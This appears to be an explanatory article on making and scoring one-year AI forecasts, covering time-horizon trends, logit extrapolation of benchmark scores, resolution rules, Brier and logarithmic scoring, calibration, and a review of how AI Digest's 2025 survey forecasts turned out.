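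| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | new, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 25 hours |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 10-fold | 54 hours |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

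The forecasts differ nearly fivefold, depending only on where the trend starts and which tasks METR used. A trend with a more recent start is more relevant to next year but is fitted to fewer models. Changing the tasks made the trend faster, mainly because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models such as GPT-5. According to Newsroom America's account of the November 2026 update, METR's latest doubling time is four months, which is close to the 131-day row and gives 8-fold growth in a year.

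The growth rate is more dependable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasting that next year's best horizon will be eight times today's is therefore safer than forecasting a number of hours. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

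### Extending a score that can't pass 100%

Benchmark scores need a different scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 50% to 70% in a year (again, an invented case). A straight line would take it to 90% next year and an impossible 110% the year after. Forecasters avoid this by converting the score s to its log-odds, or logit,

logit(s) = log(s/(100 − s)),

extending a straight line on that scale, and converting the result back. In the example, the odds of success rose from 50:50, or 1, to 70:30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 2.33 again gives odds of 5.44, which is a score of 84%. Another year gives 93%.

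*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses the logit because it spreads out scores that crowd together near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale it is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.

There is also a reason to expect the line to be roughly straight. A benchmark contains tasks of varying difficulty. While a model is too weak for nearly all of them, improvements barely affect its score. The score then climbs steadily, and slows again when only the hardest tasks remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents this with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

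s = 100/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the tasks are more similar in difficulty. The logit of s is α(C − D), so the logit rises steadily if capability does. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that a sigmoid function of training compute fit the best scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, about as well as a more flexible curve did.

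Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested such curves by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting directly from a model's release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they extended the trend in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and then converted the rating into a score. Using this method, they forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and that models in a simple scaffold would score 54%. The gap between those forecasts is several times the method's typical error, so a forecaster has to know which kind of system a question is about.

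A benchmark's real ceiling may be below 100%, because even a perfect agent will lose marks if some tasks contain errors, as 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks did. With a ceiling of 90%, the formula becomes log(s/(90 − s)), and the invented scores of 50% and 70% give forecasts of 82% for next year and 87% for the year after, instead of 84% and 93%. The choice of ceiling matters much more near the top of the range than in the middle. The ceiling can also be above the nominal full mark. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a strong reference solution scores 1, Pimpale and colleagues set it at 1.67.

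Some forecasters predict a lower score than the curve gives when a benchmark is close to its ceiling. In January 2026, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks would rise from 154 to 169 during the year. An index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, but Cotra expected closer to 80% because progress would probably slow near the top. A sigmoid already flattens there, so lowering the forecast further requires a separate reason, such as faulty questions.

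Even an accurate forecast of a model's score may not help much in predicting what the model will be good for. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small rise in score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse.

### When trends break

Forecasters have missed some trend breaks and expected others that never happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and this might have raised the 50% horizon to 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. The doubling time had shortened from 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but there had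 been no big jump.

Cotra made the opposite mistake a few months later. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and no longer thought any solid trend ruled out full automation of AI research in the near future.

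Knowing what drives a trend can help a forecaster judge whether it will last, but this is hard to do in advance. *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing. Other evidence so far suggests an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR thought AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

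An exponential trend has to end eventually, but METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

A trend can continue after the test used to measure it has stopped being useful. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of their release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says that nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge future models, because nobody has built those tests yet. Time horizons also become harder to interpret as tasks get longer. Cotra notes that a month-long software project often consists of smaller pieces that different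 people can do at once. A company could give those pieces to many agents, so a model that manages 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any length.

### Adjusting for the case, and chaining several steps

After working out the base rate and the trend, the forecaster adjusts for evidence about the particular case. Suppose the maker of the late product with a 57% chance has just started a limited release, and that this step is twice as common among products that ship within the year as among those that don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then doubles the odds from 4:3 to 8:3, which raises the chance to 73%. The evidence should change the forecast only if it distinguishes this product from the reference class. If all the past products had also started a limited release by month 4, the base rate already accounts for it.

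Other questions require several things to happen. Suppose someone asks whether an agent will be released, reliable and widely used within a year. With illustrative probabilities of 0.85 for release, 0.5 for reliable use if the company releases it, and 0.4 for wide use if it is reliable, the answer is

0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 17%.

For each probability after the first, the forecaster has to assume that the earlier steps have happened and allow for when they happen, since an agent released in month 11 has only a few weeks to gain users.

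The 17% is the chance that all three steps happen. The total chance of wide use is higher because people also adopt unreliable products. If an unreliable agent had a 0.2 chance of wide use after release, that would add 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8.5%, for a total of 25.5%.

Some forecasters distrust long chains of probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. (Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%.) Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue against estimating probabilities by listing stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump. Surviving the early stages would have meant that Trump was a stronger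 candidate than Silver thought, and so more likely to survive the rest.

The multiplication is still correct, and a single nomination can't prove that 2% was wrong. But the objection is a good reason to check the result by also estimating the final outcome directly. If about a third of comparable agents became reliable and widely used within a year, a chain that gives 17% probably has a step whose probability is too low.

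### How wide should the range be?

A forecast of a quantity should be a range that reflects uncertainty about the method as well as the data. For example, a forecast made when Opus 4.5 was the leading model might estimate the best 50% horizon one year later. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. If growth over the year could be anything from 3.3-fold to 8-fold, multiplying the low ends gives 9 hours and multiplying the high ends gives 97. That range is too wide if the two errors are independent, because they are unlikely both to be extreme in the same direction. Treating the growth figures as a 95% interval too, and combining the errors on a logarithmic scale, gives a central estimate of 27 hours and a range of about 13 to 70.

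Cotra's range for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance of a lower value and a 20% chance of a higher one. Cotra later guessed more than 100 hours, far above that range, although by then METR could no longer measure such long horizons well. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion and a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The range extends much further above the median than below it, which makes sense for a quantity that grows by multiplication.

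### Do base rates help when the technology is changing quickly?

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* argues that the outside view usually gives more realistic estimates than studying a project's details, when people are equally good at both. Someone who looks closely at a case can nearly always find a reason to expect it to go better than the others, as the thesis-writing students did. Using base rates also helps protect forecasts from excitement, which is common in AI.

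The critics' best reply is that this evidence comes from projects such as roads and railways, where new cases resemble old ones. The same paper concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, but says this happens in very few cases. It may happen often in AI. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues that it isn't reasonable to give every attempt at a new technology the same chance of success. Later attempts can build on earlier failures, so counting those failures may make success look less likely just as it is getting closer.

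A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly a long-run rate can become outdated. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. On 8 May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

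Defenders of base rates can answer that the experts should have used a more recent one. The doubling time since 2024 was also based on past cases, and it would have given a better forecast. Forecasters can also treat breaks in trends as a reference class, by checking how far earlier one-year extrapolations missed and widening the next range to match. This works less well if each year is less like the last, because past misses will then understate how far the next forecast could miss.

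AI capability, release and use don't all change at the same speed. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long to change the economy as electricity did, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. However, there is evidence that progress on benchmarks has far outpaced progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

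A recent trend with a wide range is a better starting point than a long-run average for forecasting next year's benchmark scores. Older base rates remain more useful for steps that better models don't directly speed up, such as getting a permit or persuading a hospital to change its procedures.

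## How are forecasts settled and scored?

When the year is over, someone has to decide whether each forecast came true, and people often disagree about what happened. Careful forecasters therefore write the rules for settling a question before anyone answers it. Good rules specify an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for the answer. For questions about what an AI system can do, they also specify the test conditions.

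In a Manifold market based on a question in AI Digest's survey for 2025, traders bet on the best average score that an AI system would reach on RE-Bench's seven problems by 31 December 2025, with AI Digest as the source. They choose between ranges such as 0.8–1.0, and a score exactly on a boundary counts towards the higher range. The system's computing power may not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same work. If there is evidence that the tasks were in a model's training data, its score can be lowered or thrown out.

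For RE-Bench, the rules also allow a system to make many attempts and keep the best, because the people who set the human scores could see their own results as they worked. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey counted only single attempts, because working programmers have no answer key. Neither rule gives AI an advantage that people lack, but a forecaster who missed the difference could be far off on one of the questions.

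### One model, two scores

The question "Will any AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" can't be settled unless it names the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another.

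ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups, both of which ARC Prize had already used on the previous model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

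Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and the adapted setup to see how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. A business deciding whether to buy the model would probably care more about the adapted score. "The best score" could also mean the top result in ARC Prize's competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The competition's winning systems are open source and run offline.

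Someone writing the question in spring 2026 might not have known how much the choice mattered. OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) only on 29 July, after puzzling over the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. Question writers can't foresee every such dispute, but they can name a leaderboard and say which column counts if it has several.

### Answers that change after the deadline

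A published result may also turn out to be wrong. AI Digest's survey asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It would also have changed the answer from no to yes on a question about whether AI would match the human baseline of 72.4%, which was set by computer science students.

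Even that comparison is inexact, because OSWorld's tasks had changed. Its maintainers altered most of them in July 2025 and later edited a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The survey avoided this problem for Cybench, a set of hacking problems, by specifying the 40 tasks as they stood in August 2024. But Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on only 39 of them, and it solved 32, or 82%. On the full set it would have scored either 80% or 82.5%, so the missing task made little difference in this case.

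The gap was larger on RE-Bench. The survey asked about seven tasks, but the score that settled the question, 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five. That score falls in the 1.0–1.2 range on Manifold's scale. Gemini's seven-task score would have fallen in the range below if it had averaged less than about 0.68 on the two missing tasks, and in the range above if it had averaged about 1.38 or more. In practice, a question about the best score by any AI system is settled by the best published score, and Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if someone had tested them.

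Companies can also change what a question measures. In the survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked for forecasts of the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. During the year, xAI bought the social network X, which had large sales unrelated to AI models. The organisers decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. This kept to the purpose of the question but replaced a reported number with their own judgment.

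In other cases, the organisers stick to the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about governments restricting the release of AI systems. The US government later issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction, but it didn't count because the rule required a restriction on release and Anthropic had already released both models. Strict readings protect forecasters who read the rules closely and leave the person settling the question less room to favour one side, though they can feel perverse.

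The person who settles the forecasts may also be a contestant. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how to settle AI Digest's survey and chose the scoring method. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he says this was why he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a yes-or-no question has an answer, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a number. The Brier score is the most common. It is the average of

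(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The score they should expect is

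p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so forecasters can't reduce it. The term before it is smallest when the stated probability q equals the believed probability p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Scoring by plain distance from the outcome isn't proper, because someone who believes 70% would expect an average error of 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

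The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and worse forecasts are more negative. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores −0.69 whatever the outcome. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

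The logarithmic score better distinguishes forecasters who disagree about rare disasters, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance may determine what a government does. A single typing error or badly worded question does less damage to a forecaster's Brier score.

### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey included four yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models could be. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. These included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and model autonomy, which covers abilities such as evading attempts to shut a model down. Respondents estimated how likely OpenAI was to report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025.

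| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.1600 | −0.51 |
| CBRN | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.4900 | −1.20 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.1225 | −0.43 |
| Average of the three | | | | 0.2575 | −0.72 |
| Always answering 50% | | | yes | 0.2500 | −0.69 |

Under both scoring rules, the median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time would have. Nearly two thirds of the total Brier penalty came from the CBRN question. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, which seems to have been right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated this.

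The fourth question asked whether persuasion would rise from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the organisers declared the question void. If they had settled it as "no", on the grounds that OpenAI never reported a high level, the average Brier score over the four questions would have been 0.233, slightly better than the score from answering 50% to every question.

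The CBRN question was nearly excluded too. The April revision also changed how OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to treat the question as ambiguous. The organisers later settled it as "yes". If they had excluded it, the two remaining questions would have given an average of 0.141, which looks respectable. That one decision about wording moved the average from better than a coin flip to worse than one, although no forecast had changed.

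### Better than what?

A score of 0.2575 is hard to judge by itself, because some questions are much harder than others. A skill score compares it with the score of a simple rival method:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(rival's Brier score).

The three forecasts have a skill of −3% relative to constant answers of 50%. Someone who assumed that OpenAI's ratings would not change, and so gave each rise a 0% chance, would have scored 1, and the forecasts' skill relative to that baseline is +74%. Both comparisons are fair, so a forecaster who reports skill should choose the baseline before knowing the outcomes. For product releases, a base rate from past announcements would be a more demanding baseline than 50%.

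Metaculus also scores forecasters against each other. Its "peer score" is based on the difference between one person's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. A hard question lowers everyone's score, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. By February 2025, eight Metaculus forecasters had answered copies of two of the survey's questions, giving an 85% chance to the cybersecurity rise and 25% to the CBRN rise. They score 0.35 higher than the survey's median on cybersecurity and 0.18 lower on CBRN, so their total is higher.

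But they started later than the survey, which had closed on 20 January. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini with a medium rating for autonomy, an early sign that its ratings were rising. Comparing forecasts made at different times partly measures who had seen the latest news. To allow for this, the AI Futures Project also has separate rankings for people who answered the survey before and after OpenAI demonstrated o3. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works there, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the demonstration.

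The same problem affects forecasts that people revise. Scoring only Metaculus' last median forecast for GPT-5, which was a week off, would credit the forecasters with foresight they didn't have at the end of 2023. For a one-year forecast, it makes more sense to score the version from twelve months before the deadline, or to average the score over every day the question was open.

### Calibration

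Calibration is a separate test of whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. A grader collects all the forecasts near 70%, calculates what share came true, and does the same for the other probabilities. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true half the time is overconfident.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still uninformative. Suppose 60 of 100 announced products ship within six months. Forecaster A gives every product 60%. Forecaster B gives half of them 90%, of which 45 ship, and the other half 30%, of which 15 ship. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help someone decide which product to wait for. B also has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with A's 0.24 (lower is better). The score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a forecaster who wants to improve needs to look at each separately.

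### Scoring a range

A wide enough range always contains the true value, so the interval score, which grades forecasts of a quantity, adds a charge for width. For a range from L to U that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside the range),

and lower is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point of width costs 1 and each point of error outside the range costs 10. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the score for certain, and saves 10 if the true value lies above it. That is worth doing until the chance of a higher value has fallen to one in ten. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best strategy is to leave 10% on each side, which is what an honest 80% range does.

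The corrected OSWorld result shows how the rule works. The three ranges below are invented.

| 80% range | Score if the result is 66.3% | Score if the result is 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 20 + 10 × 2.6 = 46 |
| 40% to 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

The narrow range scores best by a wide margin on the original figure, but the 40%–80% range scores best on the corrected one. The range that covers every possible result does not score best on either figure.

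### Readers' 90% ranges

In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics such as the value of leading AI companies, the price of using a model and the harm AI might cause. For most questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. In February 2025, long before any outcome was due, Carlini (2025) analysed the answers and found that many ranges were far too narrow.

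Readers' ranges can reveal overconfidence before the outcomes are known because they can contradict each other. One question asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers gave 90% ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the true value, whatever happened in 2027, even though anyone could have entered 0% to 100% and been certain to be right. Well-calibrated 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten on average, so a question on which at least half must miss is strong evidence of overconfidence.

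Some readers were probably wrong from the start because they put the top of their range below 50%. Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could already have beaten half the field in some contests when the survey opened. On another question, a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. One respondent, whom Carlini praises, chose $2 billion to $20 trillion.

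Carlini reports overconfidence on every question and in both directions, among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and people who expected it to come to nothing. It was milder among readers who thought that training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars, who tended to give wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below one billion. The form also capped answers to one question at $3 trillion. A good number of readers expected the 2030 figure to reach or pass that limit, and Carlini regretted not setting it higher.

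The readers had no score at stake, and some may have entered a best guess with a small margin instead of working out a 90% range. That would make the exercise a poor measure of how experienced forecasters behave. Respondents to AI Digest's survey did better with their 80% ranges, which contained the true value 58% to 87% of the time, depending on the question. Still, when someone gives a confident range for next year's AI, it is useful to know whether they have ever had one scored.

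### How many forecasts does it take to show skill?

Luck has a large effect on short records. If a forecaster has a probability h of being right each time, and the forecasts are independent, the standard error of their hit rate after n forecasts is

√(h(1 − h)/n).

This is the typical distance between a forecaster's observed hit rate and their long-run rate, which the table assumes is 70%.

| Forecasts | Standard error | Hit rates to expect 95% of the time |
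|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 42% to 98% |
| 25 | 9.2 points | 52% to 88% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 66% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67% to 73% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many forecasts. A grader would need about 180 forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Most people who publish annual predictions about AI make a few dozen at most.

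Three forecasts give almost no evidence of how accurate the forecasters are. If the survey's probabilities for OpenAI's risk levels had been exactly right, and the three outcomes independent, the forecasters would still have had a 40% chance of a Brier score above 0.25, based on the eight possible combinations of "yes" and "no". Their expected score would have been 0.226, not far below their actual score of 0.2575.

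The outcomes were also linked. One company decided all three ratings, and the same advances in reasoning models pushed several of them up. o3-mini settled the autonomy question, and deep research, which ran on a version of o3, settled the cybersecurity question. If the outcomes were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise. If they were linked as strongly as possible, that chance was 30%, the probability of the least likely rise. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated a single event rather than had a run of bad luck.

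Links between outcomes limit how much anyone can learn from a single year, however many questions it includes. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts give a hit rate about as precise as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a hundred forecasts are worth about nine, and no number of further questions could raise that above ten. Forecasters' answers are linked as well. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers to one of the survey's questions tended to give high answers to most of the others. In a year of fast progress those people will do well on many questions at once, and a slow year would have put their rivals on top. Large numbers of respondents don't solve this either, because 400 people answering one question are all waiting for the same outcome.

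Better evidence takes more years to collect. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Grading such a set early can distort the result, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. In May 2025, AI Digest had settled two of its four risk-level questions, both as "yes". A forecaster who gave every question a high probability would have scored very well that month, however the other two later resolved.

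## How accurate have recent one-year forecasts been?

By January 2026, every deadline in AI Digest's survey had passed, and its organisers could compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Respondents did about as well as a coin flip on OpenAI's risk levels. Seven other questions required numerical answers. Two of the median answers were almost exactly right, but the median for AI companies' revenue was too low by nearly half.

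### The survey for 2025

Most respondents already followed AI closely. Binksmith and colleagues promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Well-known researchers such as Cotra, Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford shared their forecasts, which may have drawn in their followers. In *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, Jonas_ (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part and to encourage "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers" to do the same.

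According to Epoch AI, 73% of the 421 respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The starting values in the table date from before OpenAI demonstrated o3. The last column gives the actual change as a percentage of the change the median respondent expected, so 100% is a perfect forecast and 200% means the quantity changed twice as much as expected.

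| Quantity | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
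| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. The combined figure came within a point of the outcome because the errors of two groups of respondents offset each other. About a third answered before the o3 demonstration, and their median was roughly 30 points too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was roughly 10 points too high. If the survey had opened three weeks later, the forecast would have been a moderate overestimate.

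Epoch AI's reviewer made a larger error in the same direction. In May 2025 the reviewer expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The reviewer later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25%, a figure from OpenAI's own testing. On Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, o3 never scored above 18.7%.

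### Hacking and programming

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Few respondents explained their answers, but some of those who did said only that the tasks seemed hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This was reasonable to consider, because only published results counted, but companies were less reluctant to publish than respondents expected.

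The organisers had also given respondents an outdated baseline. They said the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Going from 35% to 62% triples the odds of solving a task. Tripling the odds from 45% gives about 71%, so the outdated baseline could account for nine of the 20 missing points. It probably accounts for fewer, because it can't have misled respondents who ignored the trend.

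Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than expected. Respondents had argued for fast progress because the tasks suited reasoning models, companies trained hard for this benchmark in particular, and scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Some used o3's score of 72% as their baseline, although the survey's rules excluded it.

Epoch AI found all three arguments broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. It estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, too few to explain the gap. But 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all those models had solved together.

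### How much of the revenue error came from an old baseline?

The survey listed annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. OpenAI's figure was from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, so respondents should have started from roughly $6.4 billion.

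The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its baseline in a year. Applying that multiple to the corrected baseline gives $21.8 billion, which removes 40% of the $14.4 billion error. Epoch AI instead tripled the corrected baseline, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. This gives $19.2 billion and removes only $3.2 billion, or 22%, of the error.

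Because revenue grows multiplicatively, it makes more sense to split the error into factors. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The corrected baseline was 1.36 times the survey's, and revenue then grew 4.75-fold, which is 1.40 times the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast. These two factors multiply to 1.9 and are similar in size, so the old baseline explains about half of the miss.

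The old figure probably explains at most that much, because the survey printed the date beside OpenAI's figure. A careful respondent would have allowed for sixteen months of growth instead of twelve. Growth of 3.4 times in sixteen months is about 2.5 times a year, the rate many respondents said they expected. Anyone who reasoned this way had already corrected for the old figure and underestimated how fast the companies would grow.

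Respondents might also have misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the yearly total, while the other 22 explanations were too vague to tell. The survey notes included OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025, so its annualised figure in December would have to be higher. The median forecast for three companies together was $16 billion, only $4.4 billion more than OpenAI's projection for the year.

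Other forecasters who answered the same question made nearly the same error. In February 2025, the median forecast of eight people on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was $16.3 billion for all three companies combined. The *AI 2027* scenario did much better. It projected $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the company reached about $20 billion.

### Public concern

The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. The forecasting survey asked participants to predict what percentage would give an answer in Gallup's category "advancement of computers/technology". For comparison, crime, education and race relations each stood at 2% in April 2025. Some forecasters predicted more than 5% because they expected AI to take jobs or frighten people within the year.

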